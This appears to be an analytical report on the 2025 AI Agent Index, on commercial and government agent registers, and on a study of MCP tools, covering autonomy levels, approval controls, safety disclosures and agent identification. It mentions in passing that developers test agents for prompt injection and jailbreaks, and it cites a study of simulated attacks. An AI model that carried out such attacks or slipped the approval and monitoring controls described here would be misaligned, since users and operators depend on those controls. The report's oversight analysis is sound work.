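The same settings can therefore produce different levels of exercised autonomy, depending on whether the user is available to respond. Suppose the agent asks a traveller whether she minds a stopover. She acts as a consultant if she answers, but if she is away, the agent may choose a flight without her. It should still wait for her at checkout, because buying the items in a cart requires user input.

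A ChatGPT agent user can follow the work in two views, one showing the agent's reasoning and actions and the other a simplified picture of its desktop, and can pause or stop it at any time. For sensitive tasks, a watch mode requires the user to supervise. The pricing doesn't discourage users from staying involved. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page, Plus subscribers get 40 agent messages a month, and only the initial request counts towards the limit, so answering the agent's questions or completing a login doesn't use up messages.

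### Perplexity Comet

Comet is a web browser with a built-in agent, which Perplexity advertises for jobs from managing inboxes to ordering groceries. Staufer and colleagues place it at L4 to L5, the highest range in the Index. They contrast it with ChatGPT Agent because Comet keeps working by itself once a user has started it.

The evidence for that rating is weaker than the case study suggests. The AI Agent Index's *Comet* page says it is unclear whether Comet is L4 or L5, because the annotators had not seen it ask for approval. Approval requests separate L4 from L5, but a few sessions without one cannot show that Comet would never ask, for example before a large purchase. The approval field contains "Not applicable", but "None found" would have been more accurate, since Comet can take actions that might call for approval, such as buying groceries.

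The entry also records more user control than the paper, which describes Comet as having no means for user involvement during a task. According to the entry, the browser is tinted while the agent works, a sidebar lists the agent's actions, and the user can pause or stop it at any time. Both descriptions can be correct if "involvement" means steering. A user who sees Comet put the wrong coffee in the basket can stop it but has little opportunity to correct the choice and let it continue.

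Perplexity had announced new approval steps before the Index's cutoff date. AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025), published in November, reports that Comet now needed explicit approval to click links, fill in forms or extract data. The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety* describes a narrower set of mandatory stops, at steps such as logging in to an account or making a purchase. When a user types a request into the browser's search bar, Comet may also ask whether it should do the task itself. The user can then do the task herself, allow Comet to do it once, or allow it from then on.

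The two reports differ on how often Comet asks, but if either is right, Comet was an L4 agent by the end of 2025 and its entry was already out of date. Ongoing permission weakens the control further, because a user may forget months later that she granted it.

### HubSpot Breeze

Customers control HubSpot Breeze agents mostly through how they set them up. Staufer and colleagues rate the design stage at L1 to L3 for autonomy, slightly higher than for enterprise platforms in general. They rate triggered agents at L5 because these can run without the approval that Breeze requires by default.

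Breeze uses tool permissions and user roles to restrict what an agent can access, instead of filtering what the model writes. If an agent's role does not allow it to delete contacts, it should be unable to delete any, even if the model misreads an instruction. But an agent that is allowed to edit contacts could still fill a thousand records with wrong phone numbers.

Staufer and colleagues call this focus on internal databases and tools a natural sandbox because it limits the agent's effects on the outside world. The description fits an agent that cleans up sales records, but it fits less well if one of the connected tools sends email to customers, because a mistake then immediately affects people outside the company.

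HubSpot advertises "customizable guardrails" and approval workflows for its agents, which agrees with the Index on approvals. Grazitti's *The complete HubSpot Breeze Agent guide for GTM teams* (2026), a vendor's guide from August, reports that HubSpot was testing a workflow action called "Run Agent" with selected customers, as a way to coordinate several agents. If HubSpot releases it widely, customers will need to know whether an approval step in one agent also covers the agents that run after it, which they could not learn from a single autonomy level for Breeze.

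### One indexed browser has closed

ChatGPT Atlas, one of the five browser agents and one of the five agents with a watch mode, is no longer a current product. In February 2026 OpenAI made Atlas's agent mode more persistent on repetitive work, such as going through hundreds of emails, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*. In July the company announced that it would close the browser. *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the closing date and said that Atlas's agent functions were moving into ChatGPT and Codex.

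OpenAI launched an agent called ChatGPT Work at the same time. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, and quotes OpenAI's claim that the new tool can stay with a project for hours. PPC Land's *OpenAI kills Atlas browser, folds it into new ChatGPT Work agent* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Work completes the steps without ongoing supervision.

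A longer run does not by itself mean a higher autonomy level. An agent that works for three hours but asks before every payment is L4, while one that buys a train ticket in two minutes without asking is L5. Run length does affect which controls are practical. A user can reasonably watch a browser for two minutes, but hardly for three hours, so oversight of long tasks has to rely more on approval requests that reach her wherever she is and on a trace she can check later.

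### Do the agents run unsupervised?

In its coverage of the Index, the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that autonomy was increasing faster than governance. It also reported that several of the indexed systems, including ChatGPT Agent, Comet and HubSpot Breeze, could already act inside business software with limited human oversight. The Index shows what these products allow, but this is not evidence that they generally run unsupervised.

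A range of autonomy levels can mean different things for different agents. Claude Code's L1 to L4 reflects settings that a user can choose, while ChatGPT Agent's L2 to L4 reflects what can happen within one task. Breeze's two levels apply to different stages of its use, and Comet's L4 to L5 mostly reflects the annotators' uncertainty. For at least some users of these agents, the top of the range is not the normal level of autonomy.

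The claim is weakest for chat assistants, which stop after every turn, and for ChatGPT Agent, which has approval steps, a watch mode and a stop button. It is also doubtful for Comet after the November update. It is strongest for enterprise agents that run on triggers, because they can start with nobody present and the public documents often do not show how a customer would follow an individual run. Even with these agents, a customer may have kept an approval step, such as the one HubSpot requires by default.

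## Who makes the indexed agents, what they are for and what is disclosed

The 30 agents in the Index come from 22 developers. Staufer and colleagues report that US-incorporated companies make 21 of the agents and Chinese companies make 5. The other four come from Germany (SAP and n8n), Norway (Opera) and the Cayman Islands (Manus). These figures count agents, so OpenAI is counted five times. The US share is smaller when counted by company, at 13 of the 22 developers.

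Developers advertise 12 of the agents for research and summarising information, 11 for automating business tasks in areas such as HR, sales and customer support, and 7 for operating websites and apps, for example to fill in forms or make bookings. The grouping is rough, since it has no category for coding, the use Anthropic advertises for Claude Code. It is also based on developers' own descriptions, not records of use.

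The agents' tools mostly follow from these uses. Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms connect to customer databases and update records in them. Four agents edit files and run commands, and all five browser agents click, type and move between web pages.

### Most agents run on someone else's model

Almost all the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Staufer and colleagues report that only the companies behind those families and the Chinese developers run their agents on their own models. Nine enterprise platforms let customers choose between models from different providers.

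*Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a University of Cambridge press release from February 2026, quotes Staufer's warning that a price change, an outage or a safety regression in one model could affect hundreds of agents. A safety regression is a new version that behaves less safely than the old one. A customer who can choose models could switch from GPT to Claude during an outage, but earlier tests with GPT are weak evidence of how the agent will behave with Claude.

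Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that concentration also has an advantage, because evaluators can focus on a handful of models. This makes it easier to find faults in the models themselves, but not faults that arise from a particular agent's tools and permissions.

### Nobody sees the whole agent

Suppose the furniture wholesaler from the earlier example runs its refund agent on HubSpot Breeze. Breeze automatically selects an OpenAI model, and one day it switches the agent to a newer one. A shop emails to ask how refunds work. The new model treats the question as a refund claim, and the agent pays the shop €150.

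OpenAI tested the new model before releasing it, but not with this refund tool and €200 limit. HubSpot may see only part of what its customers run. The wholesaler's employee knows what a genuine claim looks like, but she tested the agent with the old model and cannot inspect the new one. The shop sees only the payment. They may all have done their part properly, but nobody tested the combination that failed.

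Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party is clearly responsible, and that evaluations should test agents with the tools they actually use. The business that deploys an agent is best placed to run these tests because it has the complete set-up. But it may also have the least expertise in testing AI, especially if it chose the platform to avoid technical work.

Responsibility is less divided for ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI makes the model and the software around it and can see how people use the product, so it can coordinate safeguards across all three. But it has little control over the websites and outside tools the agent uses.

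Consumer products tend to have built-in guardrails: eight agents restrict what their tools can do, and seven have defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in content that the agent reads. Platforms for building agents mostly offer guardrails as options. According to the AI Agent Index entry for Salesforce's Agentforce, customers can mark an action as public or private, and Salesforce advises them to verify a person's identity before the agent performs a private one. If a customer ignores this advice, its agent could show a stranger someone else's orders.

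Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe options for guardrails but don't describe sandboxing, the practice of running an agent in a closed environment to contain mistakes. Across all product types, nine agents have no documented guardrails.

### Why there are two totals for empty cells

The 227 empty cells make up 17% of the Index. In early press coverage, the University of Cambridge reported 198 on 20 February 2026, and Digital Commerce 360 reported 200 four days later, apparently a rounded figure.

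The figure of 198 comes from the preprint of *2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). The later version in the conference proceedings has 227, as does the Index's website. Both versions have the same cutoff date, so the increase must come from changes to the annotations or the counting, not from companies becoming more secretive.

The counts also changed for the eight safety fields, which cover guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, internal safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) and known incidents.

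| Product type | Safety cells | Empty in the proceedings | Empty in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (13 agents) | 104 | 69 (66%) | 67 (64%) |
| Browser (5 agents) | 40 | 24 (60%) | 25 (63%) |
| Chat (12 agents) | 96 | 42 (44%) | 41 (43%) |
| All 30 agents | 240 | 135 (56%) | 133 (55%) |

The University of Cambridge's press release said browser agents had the largest share of empty safety cells, at 64%. This was probably because the earlier version had swapped labels and attributed 67 empty cells out of 104 to browser agents. With eight fields per agent, the five browser agents have only 40 safety cells, while the 13 enterprise agents have 104. Enterprise agents therefore had the largest share of empty safety cells in both versions.

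The field for known incidents doesn't belong in a measure of secrecy, because an empty cell may simply mean that nothing has gone wrong. Claude Code is the only product with information in all eight safety fields, which requires a recorded incident. Manus has information in only one, presumably the incident field, since it is among the eight agents with recorded incidents. If the incident cells of the other 22 agents are all empty, leaving the field out reduces the share of empty safety cells only from 56% to 54%.

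### What developers publish about safety

Staufer and colleagues name four products with a system card about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, since in their case study of ChatGPT Agent they count only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code. The entry for Claude Code cites the system card for Opus 4.5, which is about the model, though it has a section on agentic misuse. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use has no entry of its own among the 30 indexed agents.

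The AI Agent Index entry for ChatGPT Agent shows what an agent-specific card can contain. OpenAI tested the agent for prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), misuse in cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, among other risks. It used internal datasets for the prompt injection tests, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, and 23 agents have no information on third-party testing. Of the remaining seven, Staufer and colleagues name only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex as products with documented third-party tests. ChatGPT Agent is probably one of the other four, because its entry records that an outside organisation, SecureBio, tested it for biological risks.

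Developers report capability benchmarks for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five. Staufer and colleagues see this imbalance as a weaker form of "safety washing", in which companies publish general safety principles but are selective about the evidence needed to assess risk. Developers report no benchmark results for 21 agents, so many publish little about testing of any kind. The University of Cambridge's press release goes further than Staufer and colleagues, claiming that developers share plenty of data on what their agents can do.

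### Absent or unpublished?

The Agentforce entry has "None found" for sandboxing, risk evaluation, internal safety evaluations and third-party testing, which makes it a useful test of how to interpret that label.

Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025), which the company updated in November, before the Index's cutoff date, shows that it tested Agentforce for vulnerabilities. The summary describes the tests and their scope but omits the findings. In a report to the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Salesforce also says that it checks its AI models for bias, privacy and robustness, and runs adversarial tests on those that score poorly.

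Neither document fills the gap completely. A vulnerability test checks for ways to break into a system, not whether an agent makes harmful mistakes on its own. The OECD report describes tests of models, which the Index's annotators counted as agent evaluations only if the developer related them to the agent. A cell can therefore be empty even though the company does relevant work and has publicly described some of it.

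The companies' silence is some evidence that the tests don't exist, because a company with good results could easily have pointed to them when Staufer and colleagues asked for corrections. But companies also have reasons to keep results private, since a list of weaknesses can help attackers. Large enterprise vendors probably have done security testing without publishing the results. There is too little public evidence to tell whether companies have tested how the agents themselves behave.

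### What certificates cover

Many of the Index's safety fields are empty for enterprise platforms, but these platforms often have a long list of compliance documents. Across the Index, 25 of the 30 agents have at least one documented compliance standard, while only 15 refer to an AI safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Salesforce's *Agentforce & Einstein Platform* lists a SOC 2 report and documents for ISO 27001 and ISO 42001.

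A SOC 2 report is an auditor's assessment of a company's internal controls. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* (2026) covers the security, availability and confidentiality of customer data. An auditor doesn't need to check whether the agent refunds the right shop to confirm that strangers can't read the furniture wholesaler's order records. ISO 42001 is more relevant because it covers how an organisation manages AI, but it too applies to the organisation's processes, not to how a particular agent behaves.

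These documents can't replace tests of the agent, but they are useful to buyers, because an agent with access to a customer database is dangerous if the database is badly protected.

### The Chinese developers

Staufer and colleagues found that only one of the five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework, and only one had a documented compliance standard. The exception is Z.ai. However, a chart in the same paper appears to show two of the five with a safety framework, which would raise the share from 20% to 40%.

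Staufer and colleagues caution that the Chinese developers may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. The choice of standards may also put these developers at a disadvantage. Those the paper mentions include SOC 2, which comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and FedRAMP, a US government programme for cloud services. A company that sells mainly in China has less reason to obtain either. The figures show what these five developers document, but they don't show that their agents are less safe.

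### How an agent identifies itself

The people and website operators that an agent deals with have not agreed to its settings and usually can't see them. They have to know that they are dealing with an agent before they can complain about it or block it.

For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people that they are dealing with an AI. They also write that most agents do not disclose this, but missing documentation is not enough to show that. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, so if the wholesaler's refund agent replies to a shop by email, the wholesaler has to decide whether the email mentions AI.

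A completed field in the AI Agent Index may still not show whether people can tell that an agent produced what they are seeing. The entry for ChatGPT, for example, describes metadata that marks images as AI-generated. This helps someone who wants to know where a picture came from, but it doesn't tell the recipient of an email that an agent wrote it.

Websites have other ways to recognise agents. With every request, a browser sends a user-agent string, a short text that names the browser. Anyone can copy this text, so it proves little by itself. A developer can also publish the IP addresses (numbers that identify computers on the internet) from which its agent connects, and these are much harder to fake. Seven agents have both a stable user-agent string and published address ranges. Six others use strings like those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, which makes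 them look like human visitors.

ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 to sign its web requests cryptographically. The method works as follows:

1. OpenAI creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed web address, which Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists.
2. Before each request, OpenAI's software uses the private key to compute a signature from details such as the website's address and the page requested.
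3. The software sends the signature with the request and names chatgpt.com as the source.
4. The website retrieves the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if someone without the private key made the signature, or if anyone has changed the signed details.

Willison recorded a request whose signature expired after an hour, which limits how long a copied request could pass as genuine. The request's user-agent string named Chrome, so a website that checked only that string would have treated the agent as an ordinary browser.

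A valid signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's system, but not which user started the task or whether she approved this step. The signature has no effect on websites that don't check it.

Identifying an agent also doesn't settle what it may do on a website. Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs should stay away from. Six agents have crawlers that respect the file, according to their developers, while 16 have no clear public statement on how they access the web. Perplexity argues that an agent fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant, so the file's restrictions should not apply. If every agent operated on that basis, website owners would lose control over their content. But robots.txt was a tool for managing crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, and it fits poorly when one person sends an agent to buy one ticket.

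Signing has spread since the Index's cutoff date. The unofficial directory Botcrawl has entries for two more products that use it, *ChatGPT Work Cloud Browser* and *AGI Agent*. The first is from OpenAI, and the second is an agent not in the Index. Botcrawl notes that signing is not always switched on for the second.

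## Registers that companies and governments keep of their own agents

The furniture wholesaler could look up HubSpot Breeze in the AI Agent Index and learn that the platform lets agents run on triggers. It would not learn who set up its own refund agent, which records the agent can change or whether anyone still needs it. If the employee who built the agent leaves, her colleagues may not know it exists. An organisation can record these details in its own register because it runs the agents.

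SAP defines agent sprawl as a company creating or connecting agents faster than it can list them, assign them owners, control their permissions and retire the ones it no longer needs. SAP and several other software companies now sell registers to address this problem.

### What a company register can hold

Oracle has announced a product called AI Registry. Goldstuck reports in *Oracle AI World* that the registry records each agent's owner, version, permissions and status, along with the other components the agent needs to work. For agents on its own platform, Oracle also records their tool calls, the data they access and the users who invoke them, according to TK Anand, the executive in charge.

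These logs come closer than any public index to showing how much autonomy agents exercise. If the wholesaler's agent ran on Oracle's platform, the logs could show that it paid 90 refunds in one night, but not necessarily whether a person had approved them. When Oracle made the announcement, it was still developing the module for testing agents, checking them against company policy and monitoring them, and expected to release it within a few months.

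AWS Agent Registry, a product of Amazon's cloud-computing business, became generally available on 31 August, as AWS (2026) announced. Its design is better documented than Oracle's. According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, each entry has a name, a version, a type, an optional description and further details that depend on the type. For an agent, these details come from a machine-readable "agent card", which describes the agent's skills and how other software can communicate with it. (The cards in the 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index are unrelated.)

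These standard fields do not include the agent's owner, although AWS writes in its launch post that every registered agent needs an owner. Staff can name the owner in the description or in a tag. AWS plans to let customers define their own fields and make them compulsory.

Neither AWS's documentation nor Goldstuck's account of the Oracle product mentions a field for an agent's autonomy level or for the actions that need a person's permission. In AWS's registry, a developer submits a draft entry, and a reviewer, whom AWS calls a curator, approves or rejects it. Colleagues can then find the approved agent in searches. This approval applies only to the entry, so the wholesaler's curator could approve the entry for the refund agent without anyone approving the refunds it issues.

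Rejecting an agent's entry in the AWS register doesn't stop the agent from running. AWS plans to enforce the register's decisions when someone invokes an agent, which would ensure that agents are used as approved, but it doesn't do so yet. It also acknowledges that curators currently have only the information that the developer provides. Customers have to arrange their own security scans and checks for duplicates, or they can switch on automatic approval and skip the review.

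### How an agent gets an entry

A developer can fill in an AWS entry by hand or have the company's release software create it with each new version of the agent. She can also enter the agent's web address, as AWS's *Synchronize records from external sources* explains. The registry then copies the agent card from that address, including any mistakes in it, usually within seconds or minutes. Each such update returns the entry to draft so that a curator can review it again.

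All three methods depend on someone deciding to register the agent. The preview version that AWS (2026) released in April offered only manual entry and retrieval from a web address. The August version added automatic detection, which AWS describes in its documentation as follows:

1. An administrator switches detection on for all the company's AWS accounts in one region, the area where a group of data centres is located. Other regions need their own registries.
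2. AWS looks for two kinds of resource in its AgentCore service: runtimes, on which customers run agents, and gateways, which connect agents to tools. The first search can take up to 20 minutes.
3. The registry creates an entry for each resource. A curator still has to approve it before colleagues can find it, unless approval is automatic.
4. When someone changes the resource's address or certain other technical details, the registry updates the entry. It removes the entry when someone deletes the resource or its account leaves the organisation.

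If the wholesaler rebuilt its refund agent on AgentCore, a new entry would appear without anyone having to register the agent, but the entry would contain little that a manager could use.

| Field | What automatic detection would enter for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Name | A string made up of the account number, region and resource ID, without the name that the developer gave the agent |
| Type | "Agent" |
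| Version | The version at first detection, which later releases do not change |
| Address | Where other software can reach the agent |
| Source | The AWS account and resource |
| Access | For some agents, the address of the login service, but not the list of permitted clients |
| Owner, purpose, refund limit | Nothing, until staff add them |

The account number may help a manager trace the team responsible, but she would still have to ask who looks after the agent. The type can also be wrong, because AWS labels every runtime as an agent. Its detection cannot distinguish an agent from a server that only provides tools. A company that counted its entries would overstate how many agents it had until someone corrected the labels.

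An entry also does not prove that anyone uses the agent, because a forgotten agent keeps its entry as long as its runtime exists. A curator can mark an entry as deprecated, which removes it from searches, but the agent may continue to run. The registry also stops updating a deprecated entry, so it would not record later changes to the agent's address or login service.

### What scanning misses

Automatic detection covers only AgentCore, so it misses agents that a customer runs on ordinary AWS servers, on its own machines or in another company's software. AWS plans to extend detection first to its other services and then to outside platforms through partnerships. In its release notice, AWS promises "complete visibility", but in its launch post it describes unregistered agents as a fast-growing blind spot. The second description is more accurate for any company that also uses agents outside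 AgentCore.

The launch post quotes the chief information officer of Southwest Airlines, who says the register gives the airline complete visibility of the agents it has deployed. She doesn't explain how the airline checked for agents missing from the register. The testimonial is evidence that a large company uses the product, but not that the company's register is complete.

In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, who runs the governance software company Roval, describes where unlisted agents come from. Developers build agents as side projects and forget to switch them off when they change jobs. Departments connect agents to outside tools without involving the rest of the company. Software suppliers add agents, often switched on by default, to products the company already subscribes to.

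Older IT records are a poor guide to these agents because they list servers, applications and users. One application can contain several agents, and an agent that logs in as an employee can look like her, even if it uses her permissions 200 times an hour. Baum has a commercial reason to stress the problem, but his account is plausible and is supported by the limits that AWS documents for its own scanning.

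The wholesaler's refund agent runs on HubSpot Breeze, so AWS would not detect it. AWS would also miss Claude Code on an employee's laptop. The wholesaler could register both by hand, but only if it knew about them.

Some registers can import entries from other platforms. Okta sells software for managing logins, and its *Add and register AI agents* describes how customers import agents built on third-party platforms and manually register custom-built ones. Customers add an agent's owner after registering the agent, so here too an entry can exist without an owner. SAP (2025) lists connections between its AI agent hub and both its own and third-party registries.

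Registers may hold less information about agents from outside platforms. Oracle's customers can register agents from platforms such as Salesforce, but Anand acknowledged to Goldstuck that Oracle could not govern them as fully as agents on its own platform. A company that uses several platforms may therefore have detailed records of some agents and little more than the names of others.

### How complete are company registers?

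The most widely quoted figure is that only 18% of organisations have a complete inventory of their AI. It comes from *AI in motion* (2026), a survey of 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries. The IBM Institute for Business Value conducted it with the Dubai Future Foundation between late 2025 and early 2026. In the same survey, 27% of organisations knew where their AI was in use.

The survey covered AI in general, including ordinary chatbots and prediction models as well as agents. The report describes the 18% as having a "complete" inventory in one place and a "current" one in another, though a complete list can go out of date within months. On a web page about agent sprawl, IBM combines the two descriptions and applies the figure to agents alone, saying that 18% of organisations have a current and complete inventory "of their AI agents". The original report does not support this claim,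 because a company could have a good list of its agents and a poor list of its other AI, or the reverse.

IBM sells AI governance software and consulting, and the report recommends the kind of central coordination that its products provide. In its single survey, executives at organisations with poor visibility and uncontrolled growth of AI reported 22% less revenue impact from AI than those at better-organised ones. This doesn't show that a register increases revenue, because the executives assessed their own results and a well-run company may both keep good records and make more money from AI.

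A second common figure, 17%, comes from SAP LeanIX (2026). The company sells software for cataloguing IT systems, and in March 2026 it surveyed 228 enterprise architects (who plan how a company's systems fit together) and other IT decision-makers among its customers. Seventy percent of the respondents worked for companies in Europe.

The 17% is the share with visibility into how agents perform or whether they comply with the rules. A larger share, 49%, reported at least partial visibility into which agents they use or which AI features their existing applications offer. The two results are compatible because a company can know that it has a refund agent without knowing how often the agent pays the wrong shop. SAP's summary that fewer than half have visibility into an inventory of agents is closer to the 49%, but it omits that partial visibility counted.

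The sample makes both figures hard to generalise. LeanIX's customers have bought software for keeping track of their systems, so they may have better records than most companies. But enterprise architects were involved in managing agents at only 34% of the companies surveyed, so some respondents may have reported poor visibility because another department had the records. Only 44% of the companies were using agents in regular operation. Most of the others were experimenting with agents or planning to start, and those still planning had no agent performance to monitor.

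Unclear responsibility may explain some of the gaps. In 48% of the surveyed companies, several departments dealt with agents without clearly defined roles, while 37% had a designated department or team. However, 72% reported that a responsible body had to review agents before use. These reviews could provide a register's first entries, but they would miss agents that staff never submit, and somebody would still have to update the entries.

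A third survey also has a commercial interest behind it, as Saviynt, which produced it with Cybersecurity Insiders, sells software for managing identities and access. Çıtak (2026) reports that 92% of the 235 heads of security and other senior security leaders surveyed at large companies said their organisations lacked full visibility into their "AI identities". Full visibility is a demanding standard, because a company that had overlooked a single agent would fail it.

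All three surveys suggest that registers are incomplete, but all have ties to companies that sell a solution. They also rely on what respondents believe about their own organisations, and executives can't report an agent as missing if they don't know it exists. An auditor could test a register more directly by sampling agents found in expense claims, login records and software subscriptions, then checking how many have an entry. This would show what share of the sampled agents are registered, but it would miss agents that leave no trace in those records.

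### Government inventories

Governments publish some of their registers. A December 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. UK government departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public. An agent that only organizes a department's internal files could therefore fall outside it.

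Neither the American inventory nor the British template was designed to list agents. An American entry describes a use of AI, such as sorting benefit claims, which may involve one agent, several or none. The reporting instructions for the 2024 inventory had no separate field for agents, and neither did the original British template. To count agents, readers would therefore have to judge from each description whether the system takes actions through tools.

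Both registers contain some information about human oversight. For uses that could affect people's rights or safety, the 2024 American instructions included a question about whether the AI could take a significant decision or action without direct human involvement. The White House replaced the underlying policy in April 2025, so later inventories may include different questions. The British template has a section on human decisions and review, where departments describe in their own words what officials do.

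A benefits office might have an agent that reads letters, updates claimants' files and sends replies. An American agency could disclose in its entry that the agent acts alone, and a British one could explain that an official checks every tenth reply. Neither entry would show how often the official finds a mistake, or whether the checks take place at all. Like the AI Agent Index, these entries describe how agents are meant to operate and be supervised, but each covers a particular deployment.

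| | AI Agent Index | Company registers (AWS and Oracle) | Government registers (US in 2024, and UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an entry describes | A product | An agent or tool that staff registered or software detected | A use of AI (US) or an algorithmic tool (UK) |
| Who completes it | Outside researchers | Staff or automatic detection | The agency or department |
| Owner | The developer of the product | Oracle: yes. AWS: if staff add it | The agency (US) or a senior official (UK) |
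| Permissions | What the product allows | Oracle: yes. AWS: no standard field | No standard field |
| Who invokes the agent | No | Oracle: yes, on its own platform. AWS: no | No |
| Whether it is an agent | Yes, by selection | AWS: yes, but detected tool servers get the same label | No separate field |
| Autonomy | L1 to L5 | No documented field | A question about some uses (US), no scale (UK) |
| Human oversight | Approval, monitoring and stop controls | No documented field | Covered by the same question (US), or a written description (UK) |
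| Who can read it | Anyone | People with access to the company's register | Anyone |

The gaps in the company column matter because usually only the company knows which approval settings its staff have chosen. Staff can fill these gaps by hand. AWS preserves descriptions they add to detected entries, so the wholesaler could note that its agent may pay refunds of up to €200 without approval. But if someone later raised the limit to €2,000, automatic detection would not update the note.

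## What public code and tool listings show about agents' powers

What an agent can do depends largely on its tools, and developers publish many of these openly. They package them in MCP servers, small programs that offer one or more tools to any agent that supports the protocol. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 support it. If the furniture wholesaler connected its refund agent to a payment company's server, the agent might gain one tool that looks up a payment and another that sends money.

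*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) analysed 177,436 tools that developers created between November 2024, when Anthropic released MCP, and February 2026. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford. It covers many developers who are too small for the Index. Fewer than 5% of the tools come from servers that public lists mark as official products of registered companies. The study also records when tools appeared. For example, an unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added ready-made calendar tools to their chatbots.

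### How Stein sorted the tools

Stein searched GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, and added servers from Smithery, a public registry. Stein then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether each project was a server and to extract its tools from the README, the file that introduces the project. This left 19,388 servers out of 73,338 candidates.

The same model sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. For the refund agent, looking up an order is perception, working out the refund is reasoning, and paying it is action. Human validators agreed with the model on 81% of these labels.

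Stein used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to find out what work the tools support. Its 18,796 task descriptions don't fit into one prompt, so the model chose in three steps: one of 12 broad fields, then one of about 33 groups of tasks within that field, then one of about 47 tasks within that group. Validators agreed with 78% of the fields the model chose for servers. The narrower choices were less reliable, so most of the results concern the broad fields.

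O*NET also surveys workers on how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation or money. Stein used the answers, scored from 0 to 100, to grade the stakes of the occupation that each tool supports. Scores above 75 are high and scores from 50 to 75 are medium. The grade is only a rough guide to the damage a tool can do, because it is based on the occupation rather than on the tool's own powers. A tool that processes medical images gets a high grade because medical jobs do, although it cannot prescribe anything. A tool that deletes files may get a medium grade even if the files are a company's only records.

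### More use of tools that act

Action tools rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%. Browser and computer control accounted for much of the increase. Over the whole period, developers published more tools for reading than for acting, but users preferred action tools, which made up 36% of published tools and 65% of estimated use.

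The starting figure is less reliable than the later one because few people used MCP at first. Downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Stein also read each README only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so if a developer published a server that only read files and later added an editing tool, the study would count both tools from the start.

Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service came second, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. Most action tools supported medium-stakes occupations such as systems administration. Finance had more action tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern.

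### Tools that move money

Stein examined payments more closely as part of a trial with UK financial authorities, which want early warning of agents that make transactions. The model graded each payment server by how far its tools can go:

1. They only show information, such as past payments.
2. They create a payment request or link, but don't carry out the payment.
3. They pay through another company's service, such as PayPal.
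4. They pay directly, for instance by transferring cryptocurrency.

The number of payment servers rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein describes them as able to execute payments, but the chart's caption refers to servers with any payment tools, which could include some that only create links. The 34-fold increase in payment servers was roughly in line with the 36-fold increase in the total number of tools.

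The server base-mcp, one of the study's examples, gets the highest grade because it can send cryptocurrency without outside approval. An agent using it may still have to ask before paying, because the application that connects the agent to the server can hold each transfer until a person approves it.

### Do downloads measure use?

Stein had no general record of tool calls, so the study estimates use from monthly downloads on npm and PyPI, the standard public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Download figures were available for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. The study counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server.

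Suppose the wholesaler installs a server with two tools that read orders and eight that change them. If its agent reads orders a thousand times in the next month and changes none, the estimate would still include ten uses, eight of them actions.

Real agents use their tools very unevenly. In 180 test runs with Google's Gemini 3.8, *APEX-Harm* (2026) recorded 8,700 tool calls across eight servers. Code execution accounted for 87.6% of the calls and the calendar for 0.1%. These runs simulated attacks, so the proportions may differ in ordinary work.

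In the same runs, agents often used code to search files and inspect spreadsheets, though Stein's scheme counts running code as an action. A browser tool can likewise be used to buy a product or only to read its price. This is a bigger problem for the headline result, because part of the rise in action tools may come from agents using those tools to read. The 65% is therefore a better measure of what agents could do than of what they did.

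Download counts are also a poor measure of how often a server runs. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes a workstation at the security company Corelight where an AI assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Most of those starts used a copy already on the machine, so they would not have appeared as new downloads. But for 23 of the 35 servers Corelight reviewed, the recommended set-up fetches packages again, either at every launch or at each installation or rebuild. Two firms that start servers equally often could therefore produce very different download figures.

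Researchers at Glow Labs found that MCP packages no longer maintained by their developers had been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026). In some cases, a coding agent had picked the package itself, so a download doesn't show that a person chose the server.

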